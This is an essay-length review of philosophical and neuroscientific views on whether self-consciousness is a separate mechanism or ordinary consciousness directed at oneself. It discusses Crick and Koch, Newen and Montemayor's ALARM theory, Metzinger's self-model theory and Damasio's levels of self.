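# Is Self-Consciousness a Separate Mechanism or Ordinary Consciousness Applied to Oneself?

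## What the question asks

Self-consciousness is a person's awareness of themselves. Consciousness more broadly also includes experiences of colours, sounds, pains and the taste of coffee. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about how the two relate, and psychologists and neuroscientists now debate the question too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) traces the debate from Aristotle, who thought that whoever perceives anything also perceives their own existence, through David Hume, who looked inward in the eighteenth century and reported finding perceptions but never a self that had them. Some theorists now hold that self-consciousness is just ordinary consciousness directed at oneself. Others think it needs a separate mechanism, or that every experience already contains it.

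A driver sees a red light at an empty junction late at night. A moment later she notices that she is seeing it. Then she thinks, "I am the sort of person who stops." She is conscious throughout, first of the light, then of her own experience, and finally of herself as a person with habits and a past. The dispute is over what, if anything, a mind needs beyond what it uses to see the light in order to notice its own experience and think about itself.

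### Consciousness and three kinds of self-consciousness

Seeing the red light is a case of phenomenal consciousness, or ordinary consciousness for short, because there is something it is like to be in that state, as there is with pain or the smell of vanilla. A 1974 article by the philosopher Thomas Nagel made this wording standard. Raphaël Millière's *Constitutive Self-Consciousness* gives a more precise definition, on which a mental state is conscious when being in it is itself part of how things are for the subject at that moment. A state therefore isn't conscious just because it causes a feeling. If Mary has a desire for ice cream that she doesn't know about, and it makes her hungry, her hunger is conscious but her desire is not.

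People use "self-consciousness" for at least three things. One is bodily self-awareness, the awareness of one's body as one's own, as located somewhere and as distinct from the world. The driver has it when she feels her foot on the pedal. *Self-Consciousness* (2024), by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, describes how experimenters can alter this awareness with the rubber-hand illusion. They stroke a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand in time with each other, and people report feeling the touch on the rubber hand.

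Pre-reflective self-consciousness is harder to define, and some philosophers doubt that it exists. Its defenders describe it as an implicit awareness of oneself as the one having an experience, present without any thought about oneself. Jean-Paul Sartre gave the example of a man counting the cigarettes in a case. His mind is on the cigarettes, but if someone asks what he is doing, he answers at once, "I am counting." A sceptic can reply that the quick answer shows only that the man can quickly find out what he is doing. Phenomenologists, who study the structure of experience from the first-person point of view, agree almost unanimously that all experience involves this implicit self-awareness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness*.

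Reflective self-consciousness is awareness of oneself as oneself, the kind people express by saying "I am tired". The driver has it when she thinks about what sort of person she is. Her noticing is harder to classify. Millière distinguishes consciousness of oneself from consciousness of one's experience, and complains that commentators often confuse them. If the driver notices only that an experience of red is occurring, she is conscious of the experience, but if she thinks "I am seeing red", she is also conscious of herself. Most people who say that consciousness always involves self-consciousness mean awareness of experience, so the objection that nobody thinks about themselves all day long doesn't count against their view.

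Millière (2020), in *The varieties of selflessness*, divides self-consciousness more finely, into six notions: thinking of oneself, and being conscious of one's location, body, bodily actions, mental states or mental actions as one's own. *Mirror, mirror -- is that all?*, a philosophical paper, sensibly recommends asking whether a specific kind of consciousness is linked to a specific kind of self-awareness, because the general question has no definite answer.

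### What "as oneself" adds

A man looking through old photographs sees one of a boy on a beach and thinks the boy looks cold. He doesn't realise that he is the boy. He is conscious of himself, but he is not self-conscious in the relevant sense, because he does not recognise the boy as himself. The phrase "as oneself" refers to this missing recognition. Researchers look for the same difference in animals, without relying on language, by marking an animal's face and seeing whether it uses a mirror to find the mark.

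The philosopher John Perry gave a livelier example from his own life. He followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that the sack was his. He had known all along that the shopper was making a mess, but he stopped only when he thought "I am making a mess." Many philosophers conclude that thoughts containing "I" have a special tie to action and that no name or description can replace them. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever disagree. They point out that someone meeting Jones at an airport will wave only at a man he believes to be Jones, so Perry's story may illustrate the general fact that people act on things under the descriptions they have for them. This seems a fair objection to the special tie to action, but it doesn't affect the photograph case.

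The missing piece is also hard to define without circularity. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a community in which each person has a letter on the chest, for others to use, and the letter "A" on the inside of the wrist, which everyone uses to report their own actions. "A" always refers to whoever utters it, as "I" does. But these people might lack self-consciousness, since each could be reporting on one body among others. To rule this out, one has to add that a speaker uses "A" to mean "she herself", and that phrase already contains the idea being defined. Bermúdez named this circle the paradox of self-consciousness. It is a difficulty for anyone who says that self-consciousness is ordinary consciousness directed at oneself, because the man with the photograph directed his consciousness at himself and that was not enough for self-consciousness.

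### Dependence, machinery and rank

The literature tends to run together three questions, one of which is whether consciousness and self-consciousness can occur without each other. Self-consciousness is a form of consciousness, so it cannot occur without consciousness. The open question is whether there can be experience without any self-consciousness. William James coined the word "sciousness" for this possibility. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), he searched for his innermost self and found mostly small movements in the head and throat, such as the closing of the glottis when he hesitated. He reasoned that if that were all, people would not experience their own knowing while it goes on and would learn of it only in later reflection. The stream of thought would then be a stream of sciousness, which would think of objects and sort some of them into a "me" without being aware of its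 own thinking. James did not commit himself to this view. He called the passage a digression and returned to the common-sense assumption that people are directly aware of their thinking.

Those who deny that consciousness occurs without self-consciousness may be making a stronger or a weaker claim. Millière distinguishes the claim that self-consciousness is necessary for consciousness from the claim that it is merely typical of healthy adults in ordinary conditions. One convincing case of a drug experience without self-consciousness would refute the first claim but not the second. Peter Strawson, developing an idea of Kant's, made a claim that is weaker in another way. He held that a subject whose experiences belong to a single consciousness must be capable of self-consciousness, whether or not they are exercising that capacity now. An absorbed driver clearly has this capacity, but it is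 much less clear that a newborn does.

The question of machinery is whether the same mechanism, meaning the same parts and operations in a mind or brain, produces both ordinary consciousness and self-consciousness. The question of rank is whether self-consciousness is the more advanced of the two. It is the vaguest of the three questions, since "advanced" might mean later in childhood, later in evolution, or more demanding of concepts. Even within self-consciousness, Millière, in *Are There Degrees of Self-Consciousness?*, finds no obvious property by which to order the bodily, spatial and cognitive forms. Thinking about oneself requires a concept of self, while feeling one's body or seeing where one stands apparently does not, but this difference doesn't rank the bodily and spatial forms against each other. One could say that one form is higher than another if it can occur only on top of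 it, but Millière rejects this "scaffolding" model on empirical grounds. The model also treats rank as a matter of dependence, which needs an argument.

The answers can vary independently, as squaring, face recognition and reading show. Squaring a number always involves multiplying, but plenty of multiplying involves no squaring. Recognising a face by sight depends on seeing in the same one-way sense. The two cases differ in machinery, though. A pocket calculator squares 7 with the same circuits that it uses for 7 times 8, whereas some people lose the ability to recognise faces after a brain injury but otherwise see well, which suggests that face recognition uses parts that most seeing doesn't need. Reading print also depends on sight and can also fail by itself after an injury, but most people would rank it above recognising a face, which babies manage years earlier. So a proof that experience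 can occur without self-consciousness would not yet show whether self-consciousness resembles squaring, face recognition or reading.

### What dissociations can show

Psychologists often argue for separate mechanisms from dissociations, cases in which a person loses one capacity but keeps another. Suppose that after a brain injury a patient can no longer form lasting memories but can still immediately repeat a string of digits. Lasting and immediate memory may have separate mechanisms, or they may share one damaged mechanism, with lasting memory being the harder task. But some other patients are bad at repeating digits and good at learning new facts. The two kinds of patient together make a double dissociation. A difference in difficulty cannot explain both, because whichever task is harder, some patients fail the easier one and pass the harder one. Even so, the two capacities might share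 most of their parts and differ in one part each.

Consciousness and self-consciousness could be dissociated in only one direction. A person might be conscious without being self-conscious, and some researchers think such people have been found, but by definition no one can be self-conscious without being conscious. It therefore remains possible that self-consciousness is simply the first thing lost when consciousness in general is reduced. A researcher can make that explanation less plausible by showing that a subject's experience of the world stayed rich while the sense of self disappeared. If experience of the world also faded, the case is poor evidence for a separate mechanism.

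One way around the difficulty is to compare consciousness of oneself with consciousness of the world instead, since neither includes the other by definition. The missing patient would then be someone aware only of themselves. Avicenna, in the eleventh century, imagined a person created floating in a void with all senses disabled, and argued that this person would still be self-aware. Anscombe imagined an anaesthetised amnesiac in a sensory deprivation tank who could still wonder, "How did I get into this mess?" These thought experiments show at most that such a subject is conceivable.

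Another way is to look at unconscious processing. A wholly unconscious subject cannot be self-conscious, but a brain may still carry information about its owner that the owner is not aware of. Pfister, Pohl and colleagues (2012), in *Your Unconscious Knows Your Name*, had 24 people sort strings of letters into names and non-words. Before each string they flashed another for 30 milliseconds, between rows of symbols that hid it. Participants responded to a name about as quickly when the hidden string was their own name as when it was a name they had practised dozens of times. When it was the name of their partner in the experiment, they were no faster than after a non-word. Each person's name served as the partner's comparison, so the look of the words cannot explain the difference. In a later check, participants could not detect the hidden names above chance.

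Faces give a similar result. Ota and Nakano (2021), in *Self-Face Activates the Dopamine Reward Pathway without Awareness*, showed 22 women photographs for 25 milliseconds, so briefly that on nearly all trials they did not notice a face. A midbrain area involved in reward responded more to the woman's own face than to strangers' faces, while the amygdala responded more to strangers' faces. The regions of the cortex that usually respond to one's own face when it is visible did not. The differences appeared only in regions the researchers had chosen beforehand, not in a search of the whole brain, so they need to be replicated. Not every experiment finds the effect. In *Interplay between Narrative and Bodily Self in Access to Consciousness*, hidden words related to the participants had no detectable advantage over other words.

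There is also some evidence from patients. In one small study that *Questioning the dichotomy between vegetative state and minimally conscious state* reviews, three of five patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state had a stronger electrical brain response to their own name than to other names. However, clinicians often misdiagnose unresponsive patients, as *Event-related EEG power modulations and phase connectivity indicate the focus of attention* emphasises, so some of the three may have been aware of more than they could show.

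Taken at face value, these findings show that self-representation can occur without consciousness. They do not show this for self-consciousness, and they may not even involve representing oneself as oneself. A person's own name could have its effect because of a lifetime's practice with it, as Pfister and colleagues allow. The brain would then be responding to the name without representing it as one's own, much like the man with the photograph.

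Five views of how self-consciousness relates to ordinary consciousness have serious defenders. The table gives the usual form of each view, though individual authors depart from it. Francis Crick and Christof Koch assumed the first view when they began looking for consciousness in the brain.

| View | Dependence: can experience occur without self-consciousness? | Machinery: do the same parts and operations produce both? | Rank: is self-consciousness more advanced? |
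|---|---|---|---|
| Special case of consciousness | Yes, whenever the object is something other than oneself | Yes, with different contents | No |
| Self-model added to a world-model | Yes, if the world-model runs alone | Partly; the self-model is an extra component | Usually yes, as a later addition |
| Consciousness depends on awareness of one's own states | No, though this awareness is usually not itself conscious | Largely; awareness of one's own states underlies both | Only the reflective kind, one level further up |
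| Already part of consciousness | No for the pre-reflective kind, yes for the reflective kind | Yes for the pre-reflective kind, which is a feature of experience itself | The pre-reflective kind is basic; the reflective kind builds on it |
| Capacity of its own | Yes | No, or not entirely | Often yes, but the view does not require it |

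## The view that self-consciousness is a special case of consciousness

In *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, Francis Crick and Christof Koch (1990) assumed that self-consciousness is "merely a special case of consciousness" and offered no argument for this. They listed it among the topics they did not want to argue about, because they thought such arguments mostly wasted time. They left it aside, together with the will and unusual states such as hypnosis and sleepwalking.

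Another assumption in the same paper gave the view more support. Crick and Koch supposed that all aspects of consciousness, such as pain and seeing, use one basic mechanism or perhaps a few, so that understanding one aspect would go most of the way toward understanding them all. They called this assumption tentative there and plausible in a companion paper of the same year, *Some Reflections on Visual Awareness*. As for the mechanism, they suggested that attention briefly makes the neurons that represent an object's features fire in step, probably 40 to 70 times a second, and that this puts the object into short-term memory. If a driver becomes conscious of a red light in this way, she should become conscious of herself by the same process in whichever neurons represent her.

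### What the assumption made possible

If the mechanism is common to all cases, researchers can start with the easiest one. Crick and Koch chose vision because scientists already knew a lot about it and because monkeys see much as people do. Terrence Sejnowski, a colleague of Crick's, recalls in *Consciousness* (2015) the reasoning that an understanding of perception would be a solid foundation for exploring other aspects of consciousness later.

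*The problem of consciousness* (Crick and Koch, 2002) describes an experiment that shows the advantage. Nikos Logothetis and Jeffrey Schall showed a macaque a grating that moved upwards in front of one eye and another that moved downwards in front of the other. People shown such images see one direction at a time, alternating between the two. The monkey had learned to signal which direction it saw. Although the images stayed the same, some neurons in a part of the cortex that deals with motion changed their firing when the monkey's signal changed, while others did not. So some active neurons have little to do with what the animal is conscious of at that moment. The experimenters could find this out without knowing whether macaques are aware of themselves.

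Experiments on people usually follow a method that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed. Researchers show an image so briefly or faintly that participants see it on about half the trials, then compare brain activity between the trials when they saw it and the trials when they did not (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2024, *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*). The image is the same throughout, so the difference should come from being conscious of it. However, participants have to check their own experience on every trial, whether they answer "seen" or "not seen", so the comparison cancels out much of the brain activity involved in checking. Although the method is good for studying consciousness of an image, it is therefore unlikely to reveal whether consciousness of oneself works in the same way.

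The experiments that followed did little to fill the gap. *The Consciousness Theories Studies (ConTraSt) database* (Yaron, Melloni and colleagues, 2021) covers 412 experiments from 2001 to 2019 whose authors interpreted brain findings in light of at least one of four leading theories. Of these, 224 concerned the theory that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Only 12 concerned higher-order theories, on which a state is conscious because the person in some way represents being in it. The search first found 532 papers connected with higher-order theories, but most were not empirical or contained no brain data. Yaron and colleagues also trained a program to predict, from an experiment's methods alone, which of the three theories other than higher-order theories it would support. The program was right 80% of the time, compared with 68% for a guess based on how often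 each theory was supported. The choice of what to study apparently affects the conclusion, which is a reason for caution about generalising from vision to the self.

Crick and Koch (2003) said that they had concentrated on vision "as a matter of tactics", and they did not present the assumption as a finding. They listed self-consciousness and emotion among the more difficult aspects of consciousness. By then they had also proposed that each feature a person can be conscious of, such as colour or motion, depends on its own small group of neurons, without which the person cannot experience it. Some people lose colour vision after brain damage but still see shapes and movement. Crick and Koch speculated that the feeling of being the author of one's actions might also depend on groups of neurons, at the front of the brain, and that such feelings might be more diffuse and last longer than visual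 experiences.

This makes the special-case view harder to refute than it looks. Seeing colour needs neurons that seeing motion doesn't, but on this picture both sets do the same kind of job, supplying something to be conscious of. A new content may therefore need new neurons without needing a new mechanism, which would have to do something with the brain's representations that doesn't happen when we merely see. A patient who lost all awareness of himself but still saw, heard and felt pain normally would be no more of a problem for Crick and Koch than a patient who had lost only colour. They would have a problem if the brain made representations of the self conscious in a different way from other representations.

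The philosopher John Searle, reviewing one of Koch's books in The New York Review of Books, objected to a different part of the strategy. He wrote that Koch tacitly assumes a person's conscious field at any moment is made of separate building blocks. If it is, researchers can reasonably study one block and leave the self for later. But if the conscious field exists first and seeing red only modifies it, they could fully explain the experience of red without knowing what makes the field conscious or what makes it belong to someone. Neither view is generally accepted.

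### The ALARM theory

Crick and Koch gave no argument for this view, but the philosophers Albert Newen and Carlos Montemayor (2025) have since given one in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*. Their ALARM theory holds that the earliest consciousness evolved as an alarm for the body. They distinguish basic arousal, general alertness and reflexive self-consciousness, which is their name for reflective self-consciousness. Their example of a person holding a very hot plate can be adapted to illustrate all three. She feels pain and an urge to let go, which is basic arousal. She may hold on because dropping the plate could burn someone else or get her fired, and weighing these consequences takes general alertness. Or she may hold on because she wants others to admire how much pain she can stand. That takes reflexive self-consciousness, since she has to think of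 herself as someone with a mind whom other people judge.

Newen and Montemayor define basic arousal as sensitivity to pain, pleasure and other basic feelings without focused attention. They think it doesn't require the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Children born without a cortex seem to feel comfort and distress, though observers can judge this only from their behaviour. When researchers electrically stimulated part of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, in anaesthetised macaques, the animals woke and reacted to pain and other stimuli. They were not alert enough for tasks that require focused attention, and they lost consciousness again when the stimulation stopped. Crick and Koch had compared the brain's deep activating system to a television's power supply, which the set needs but which isn't its characteristic part.

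General alertness is the ability to focus on one signal among several and to shift that focus. The driver has it when she attends to the red light and ignores the radio. Newen and Montemayor regard it as people's everyday consciousness and attribute it to many other mammals, including mice. They define reflexive consciousness as consciousness that involves metacognition about oneself or another person as an agent. Metacognition usually means monitoring or judging one's own mental processes, such as how sure one is of a memory, but they extend the term to cover other people's minds. They contrast merely wanting to go to Hamburg with being aware that one wants to go. Only someone who is aware of the desire can start to restrain it or weigh it against other desires.

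| | Basic arousal | General alertness | Reflexive self-consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of experience | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Attention | Drawn by signals | Selective and goal-directed | Directed at one's own mind or another's |
| Memory | Short-term and procedural (skills and habits) | Short-term and long-term | The same, plus advanced mental time travel |
| Representation of oneself | Minimal | Advanced, but not yet as having a lasting set of beliefs and desires | As having a lasting set of beliefs and desires |
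| Main function | Alarm: escape, care for the body, generalised learning | Flexible learning and decisions | Long-term planning that takes minds into account |

### From grasping a toy to thinking about oneself

The argument that reflexive self-consciousness is a special case of general alertness starts with babies. When a baby grasps a toy, she gets information about both the toy and her own hand. Her brain can tell the two apart by comparing the commands it sends to her muscles with the signals that return from them. If the commands and signals match, she caused the change, and if they don't, it came from the world. So a mind that acts has information about itself from the start. Newen and Montemayor call this self-relational content, and they find it in the senses of owning one's body, causing one's actions and having a point of view.

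They next argue that each of these senses has simple and complex forms. A baby acts towards a goal, an older child plans several steps ahead, and a still older child chooses between plans and follows rules. The sense of a point of view develops similarly. At about nine months, babies share attention to an object with an adult. By about four years, children can usually tell when another person has a false belief, for example by predicting that someone who didn't see a toy being moved will look for it in the old place.

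The theory then combines content with level of experience. Newen and Montemayor call the combination of self-relational content and basic arousal pre-reflexive self-consciousness. They cite evidence that four-month-old infants already behave differently towards a live video of themselves than towards one of somebody imitating them. Self-relational content combined with general alertness and metacognition makes reflexive self-consciousness. They think this begins at about 18 months, when children recognise themselves in a mirror, and later extends to children's own beliefs and desires. Neither form involves a new kind of experience. The driver who thinks "I am the sort of person who stops" is applying to herself the same alertness that she used to see the light.

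Newen and Montemayor argue against adding a third kind of experience for reflexive self-consciousness, because a theory with two kinds is simpler and because they find no evidence for a third, either in how experience feels or in the brain. They also point out that awareness of one's own mind activates many of the same brain areas as awareness of other people's minds. Nobody thinks that children acquire a new form of consciousness when they first understand that someone else has a false belief, so Newen and Montemayor see no reason to think so when the belief is the child's own.

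### A new function and perhaps a new mechanism

Newen and Montemayor grant that reflexive self-consciousness has its own function, long-term planning that takes account of one's own mind and other people's. This doesn't by itself refute their view, because an old structure can acquire a new use. As Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) point out in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, dinosaurs had feathers before any animal used them for powered flight. But structures often then become specialized for their new use. The feathers that birds fly with are asymmetrical and curved in ways that suit flight, and they work only as part of a wing. Reflexive self-consciousness might be ordinary consciousness put to a new use, or it might already have become a specialized mechanism.

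Metacognition suggests that self-consciousness is a different mechanism. If self-consciousness were only general alertness with a new content, any alert creature that attended to itself would be self-conscious. But the man who failed to recognise himself in the photograph was attending to himself with full alertness. Newen and Montemayor would agree that this is not enough, since they allow that general alertness can include advanced representations of oneself. They think self-consciousness also requires representing one's own mental states as one's own. That seems to be a new operation and not just a new content, because the mind has to represent one of its states as a state that it is in. If so, self-consciousness is a different mechanism, even if it includes all of general alertness.

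Reading needs machinery that other seeing does not, yet nobody thinks readers have a special kind of visual experience. Similarly, self-consciousness could need machinery that alertness does not, even if Newen and Montemayor are entirely right about kinds of experience. They also don't claim that one set of neurons underlies consciousness in every species, and they expect birds and fish to differ from mammals. Their thesis is about how many kinds of experience there are, so their argument does not establish Crick and Koch's assumption, which was about machinery.

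Newen and Montemayor could reply that general alertness already includes a simple form of metacognition whenever an animal chooses what to attend to. But then mice should be at least a little self-conscious, and metacognition would no longer distinguish self-consciousness from the rest of consciousness.

Their case for counting only two kinds of experience also has a gap. They say at the outset that only the way the mind processes an experience's content, and not the content itself, can explain why the experience feels like anything. Later they describe metacognition as a representational format, which sounds like a way of processing. These claims are compatible, because some differences in processing may not affect how things feel, but the paper needs a rule for telling which ones do and doesn't give one. The rule can't be that two kinds are distinct when a creature can have one without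 the other. That would help to separate general alertness from basic arousal in the macaques, but on their own account many animals are alert and few recognise themselves in a mirror, so it would make reflexive self-consciousness a separate kind too. Perhaps they intend the rule to be the difference between deep brain structures and cortex, since general alertness and reflexive self-consciousness both need cortex.

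The remaining evidence comes from introspection. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* gives the example of people in a cinema who experience the film and are also aware of themselves watching it. It is hard to say whether this second awareness feels different in kind or is just one more thing they are attending to. Even if only self-conscious creatures can feel embarrassment, which Newen and Montemayor mention in toddlers at the mirror, that doesn't show that self-consciousness is a separate kind of consciousness. A person who sees red for the first time also has a new feeling, and nobody concludes that she has acquired a new kind of consciousness. Introspection neither refutes the two-kinds view nor gives it much support. The choice between the views therefore depends mostly on parsimony, which is a good guide only when the simpler theory explains everything that the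 other one does.

### The comparison with other minds

The argument from other minds is better than the appeal to introspection, but it shows something different, that a capacity may need new mechanisms without needing a new form of consciousness. Nobody posits a new form of consciousness when a four-year-old first understands false beliefs, but many psychologists do posit a new capacity, usually called theory of mind or mindreading, and they debate whether it has its own mechanisms. If self-consciousness is similar, the question about its mechanisms becomes the question about the mechanisms of mindreading. The brain data don't settle it, since Newen and Montemayor themselves say that beliefs about one's own mind have some specific neural features alongside the shared ones.

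The two cases also differ. A child who understands that Anna thinks the toy is in the box has to represent Anna and her belief, whereas a child who understands that she thinks so herself has to represent the believer as herself. Newen and Montemayor accept that reflexive self-consciousness requires this, but the comparison with Anna cannot explain it, because Anna's case does not involve it.

To explain it, they can instead start from the baby's match between muscle commands and returning signals. This is a better start than a photograph, because the man can mistake a picture of himself for a picture of some other boy, but a brain's commands go only to its own muscles, so they pick out one body without the brain having to recognise it. The match doesn't explain how a child gets from sorting changes into those she caused and those she didn't to thinking "I believe that the toy is in the box",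 since a robot could do the sorting without any thought of itself.

### Simpler in kind, more demanding in practice

On Newen and Montemayor's view, an explanation of why everyday attentive experience feels like something would also explain why it feels like something to think about oneself. The rest could be left to psychologists who study memory, planning and mindreading. But self-consciousness still requires everything that ordinary consciousness requires, plus metacognition, a grasp of lasting beliefs and desires, and, in its fullest form, the ability to imagine oneself in the future. Crick and Koch's "merely" should be read in the same way, since they also thought self-awareness was more complex than seeing.

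If reflexive self-consciousness is a form of general alertness, as the theory holds, nobody can have it without general alertness. A patient who could no longer focus on one sound among several, but could still reflect clearly on what she believes and wants, would be strong evidence against the theory. The theory allows the reverse case, an alert patient who cannot reflect on herself, so that case cannot show whether self-consciousness involves a new mechanism or only a new content.

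The boundary is less clear in the simplest forms of consciousness. Newen and Montemayor attribute minimal representations of oneself even to basic arousal. If those representations are always conscious, every experience includes some self-consciousness, and only the reflective kind is a special case. But they say the earliest self-representations may remain unconscious, which leaves room to deny this. At a more advanced level, they describe children building a lasting self-model that represents them as a whole and guides long-term plans. It is odd to call this model a content of attention, since it would have to exist while the child was attending to something else.

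## The view that a self-model is added to a model of the world

A person's self-model keeps working while they attend to other things. A driver watching a traffic light still has a rough sense of where her foot is, how she is sitting and how tired she feels. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger bases his theory of self-consciousness on such a model. On his view, people are conscious of a world because their brains run a model of it, and conscious of themselves because that model includes a model of the organism whose brain runs it. The world-model could in principle run without the self-model.

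*Précis*, Metzinger's (2005) summary of his book *Being No One*, covers six of the book's ten conditions that a representation in the brain must meet before a person becomes conscious of its content. Three are enough for the simplest consciousness he can conceive of.

### A world with no one in it

One condition is global availability, which means that many processes can use the information at once. A driver who sees a red light, for example, can look at it more closely, mention it, remember it and brake for it. Metzinger requires only that the information be available to attention and action, because people can see finer differences between shades than they can remember or name. He infers that a creature without language or concepts could be conscious. The information must also belong to one coherent model of the world, so the driver sees the red as part of a light at a junction at night.

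The content must also appear as present. A person can remember last summer or plan next year, but she does so now. Physics has no "now", and Metzinger argues that whatever seems present is, strictly speaking, a kind of memory, so the brain must construct the present, apparently by gathering events into short moments.

The remaining condition is transparency, which means that the person cannot recognise the model as a model. A creature that met only these three conditions would experience a unified world without parts, change or a self. Metzinger calls this "Selfless Snapshot Consciousness" and thinks probably no real creature has it. To get closer to human experience, he adds wholes nested within wholes, such as a face in a crowd in a street, and then change over time. Only his sixth condition, a first-person perspective, brings in a self, so the theory allows for a rich, changing scene that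 nobody experiences as theirs.

Such a scene would still occur in a particular organism, and in that weak sense it would be subjective, but it wouldn't represent the organism. Metzinger thinks that some religious experiences and some severe psychiatric states are cases of this, and researchers have since looked for others in meditation. But his conditions don't depend on these cases. Even if every human experience included a self, the conditions for being conscious of a red light might still not require one.

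### Transparency

Metzinger calls a representation transparent when a person looks through it without noticing it, as she looks through a clean window. This is nearly the opposite of the everyday sense, in which a transparent process is one that people can inspect. His example is the sheet of paper that his reader is holding. Her brain goes through many stages to produce the sight of the paper, but she cannot attend to the earlier stages, so she experiences the paper itself and not an image of it. If she were hallucinating without knowing it, the paper would seem just as real, so a representation can be transparent without being accurate.

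Transparency comes in degrees, depending on how much of the earlier processing a person can attend to. Thoughts are usually opaque. Someone wondering whether the shops are still open knows that she is only thinking and may be wrong. Emotions can go either way. People may see a friend's trustworthiness as directly as they see his face, until he lets them down and they realise that their trust was only an opinion of him. After a car accident, the whole world can seem unreal for a while.

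The lucid dream, in which the dreamer knows she is dreaming, is the most important case for self-consciousness. She takes the street, the weather and the other people to be products of her own mind. But according to Metzinger, she doesn't think of herself that way, and the person walking down the dream street still seems entirely real to her. A representation of oneself can evidently stay transparent after nearly all other representations have become opaque.

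### Adding the self

Metzinger calls the conscious part of the self-model the phenomenal self-model. It includes a person's current bodily sensations, her mood and the thoughts she is aware of having. In *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, Metzinger (2008) compares waking up to booting a computer. The organism starts up its conscious self-model in the morning because it needs one to coordinate its senses with its movements and to control its body as a whole.

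His best example is the phantom limb. Many people who have lost an arm still feel it, and some feel that it is paralysed. The neuropsychologist Vilayanur Ramachandran asked such patients to put their good arm into a box on one side of an upright mirror, imagine the phantom on the other side, and try to move both. The mirror showed the good hand where the missing hand would have been, and patients could then feel the phantom move. Knowing that the arm was gone had neither removed it from their self-model nor ended its paralysis, but seeing the reflection changed the self-model at once. So the self-model seems to behave more like perception than like a set of beliefs about oneself.

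Parts of the self-model can guide movement without being conscious. A part becomes conscious when it joins the world-model and meets the same conditions that make the sight of a red light conscious: many processes can use it, it appears as present, and the person cannot tell that it is a model. Metzinger's theory is therefore the clearest case of self-consciousness as a further process that uses the same mechanism, because the brain needs an additional representation, which it may lack or lose, but not another way of making representations conscious.

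A town map shows the streets with or without a "you are here" dot. The dot is printed in the same ink as the streets, but it lets a reader work out how far away the station is and which way to turn. In Metzinger's theory, the self-model similarly divides the contents of consciousness into oneself and everything else, so that relations between the two can become conscious, which a patch of colour does not do. The self-model also receives constant input from the organs of balance, the viscera and the upper brainstem, which keeps it steadier than any other conscious representation. It therefore differs from the contents that Crick and Koch had in mind, although the same conditions make it conscious.

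Metzinger also claims that no selves exist, only organisms with self-models that they mistake for selves. He is arguing against the idea of the self as an indivisible thing that could exist without a body, and his theory doesn't require any stronger claim than that. Having a transparent representation of a sheet of paper doesn't mean there is no paper. Someone could accept the rest of the theory and say that the self is the organism that the self-model represents.

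### From a self to a point of view

Metzinger thinks that a self-model isn't enough for a first-person perspective. The brain must also represent the organism as directed at something, for example as someone who is now looking at the colour of a book, or who is now deciding to get up for more juice. He calls this representation the phenomenal model of the intentionality relation. Intentionality is the philosophers' word for the way mental states are about things. He suggests that many animals see things and pursue goals without representing themselves as doing so.

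A person can repeat this step by representing herself as directed at her own seeing or wanting. She can then notice that she is looking at a light, or wish that she wanted something else. If she can also think in concepts, she can grasp that she has a perspective, which is reflective self-consciousness. She can understand that another person has a perspective too by including the same kind of relation in her model of him. This gives a reasonable account of the driver, whose self-model stays in the background while she looks at the light, and who then represents her own looking before she thinks about her character.

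The account is weaker on what makes the self-model a model of *oneself*. Metzinger says that transparency is decisive, because a system that cannot see its self-model as a model will seem to be in direct contact with itself. But a person's model of the paper is transparent too, and she doesn't mistake the paper for herself. Transparency can explain why the organism in the model seems real, but not why it seems to be *me*. Metzinger mentions a sense of ownership, or "mineness", which binds together a person's leg, her feelings and her decisions, and he traces it largely to the steady background of bodily presence. That is plausible for a leg but less obvious for a decision. The dot on the map is limited in a similar way, because it helps only a reader who already takes "you" to mean her. Perhaps a self-model needs no reader because it directly controls the body it represents, but that leaves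 the same gap as the baby's muscle commands did.

### A body changed by what it perceives

The neurologist Antonio Damasio also starts from a representation of the organism, but he places it earlier. *A Review Essay on Antonio Damasio's The Feeling of What Happens* (Mosca 2000) sets out the account in his 1999 book. The *proto-self* is an unconscious collection of neural patterns that map the state of the body from moment to moment. When the driver sees the red light, her brain maps the light, her pupils adjust, her neck muscles shift, and her heart may speed up. The proto-self registers these changes in her body. Further maps then represent the light together with the changes, and these maps make up the *core self*. Damasio thinks she becomes conscious of the light only at this point. The brain creates the core self again for each object. The *autobiographical self* adds memories, a name,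 likes and dislikes, and a future, and she needs it to think that she is the sort of person who stops.

Damasio wrote in the same book that "There is no consciousness that is not self-consciousness." *The self and conscious experience* (Marchetti, 2024) quotes a later passage in which he says that conscious minds arise "when a self process is added onto a basic mind process". Damasio's basic mind becomes conscious only when the self is added. Metzinger also adds a self to a mind, but that mind could have been conscious without it. In a review of the 1999 book for Scientific American (1999), Metzinger wrote that Damasio had discovered what Metzinger calls the model of the intentionality relation. Both hold that consciousness usually presents a self in relation to an object, but Metzinger requires this only for a first-person perspective.

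Damasio's evidence comes from patients who are awake but seem not to be conscious. After an absence seizure, a brief lapse of awareness, a person with epilepsy may walk out into the street without any sign of emotion or self-awareness. Some stroke patients stare into space for months in a state called akinetic mutism. They may notice their surroundings but remember nothing afterwards. Damasio concludes that emotion, the core self and consciousness disappear together. But patients who had experiences without a self might look the same, since they could neither describe the experiences at the time nor recall them later. Metzinger mentions akinetic mutism as a possible exception to his rule that experiences always belong to a whole situation, so he apparently doesn't regard these patients as simply unconscious.

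Mosca finds Damasio's levels hard to distinguish. Damasio says that people are not conscious of the proto-self but are conscious of the core self. If being conscious of something requires a further map of it, then being conscious of the core self requires a third level, and there is no obvious reason for the series to stop there. Damasio could avoid this by saying that having a core self *is* being conscious, and that nobody needs to be conscious *of* it. Mosca also points out that people can react emotionally to a film, or scream with rage, without being aware of it, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that ties emotion so closely to consciousness.

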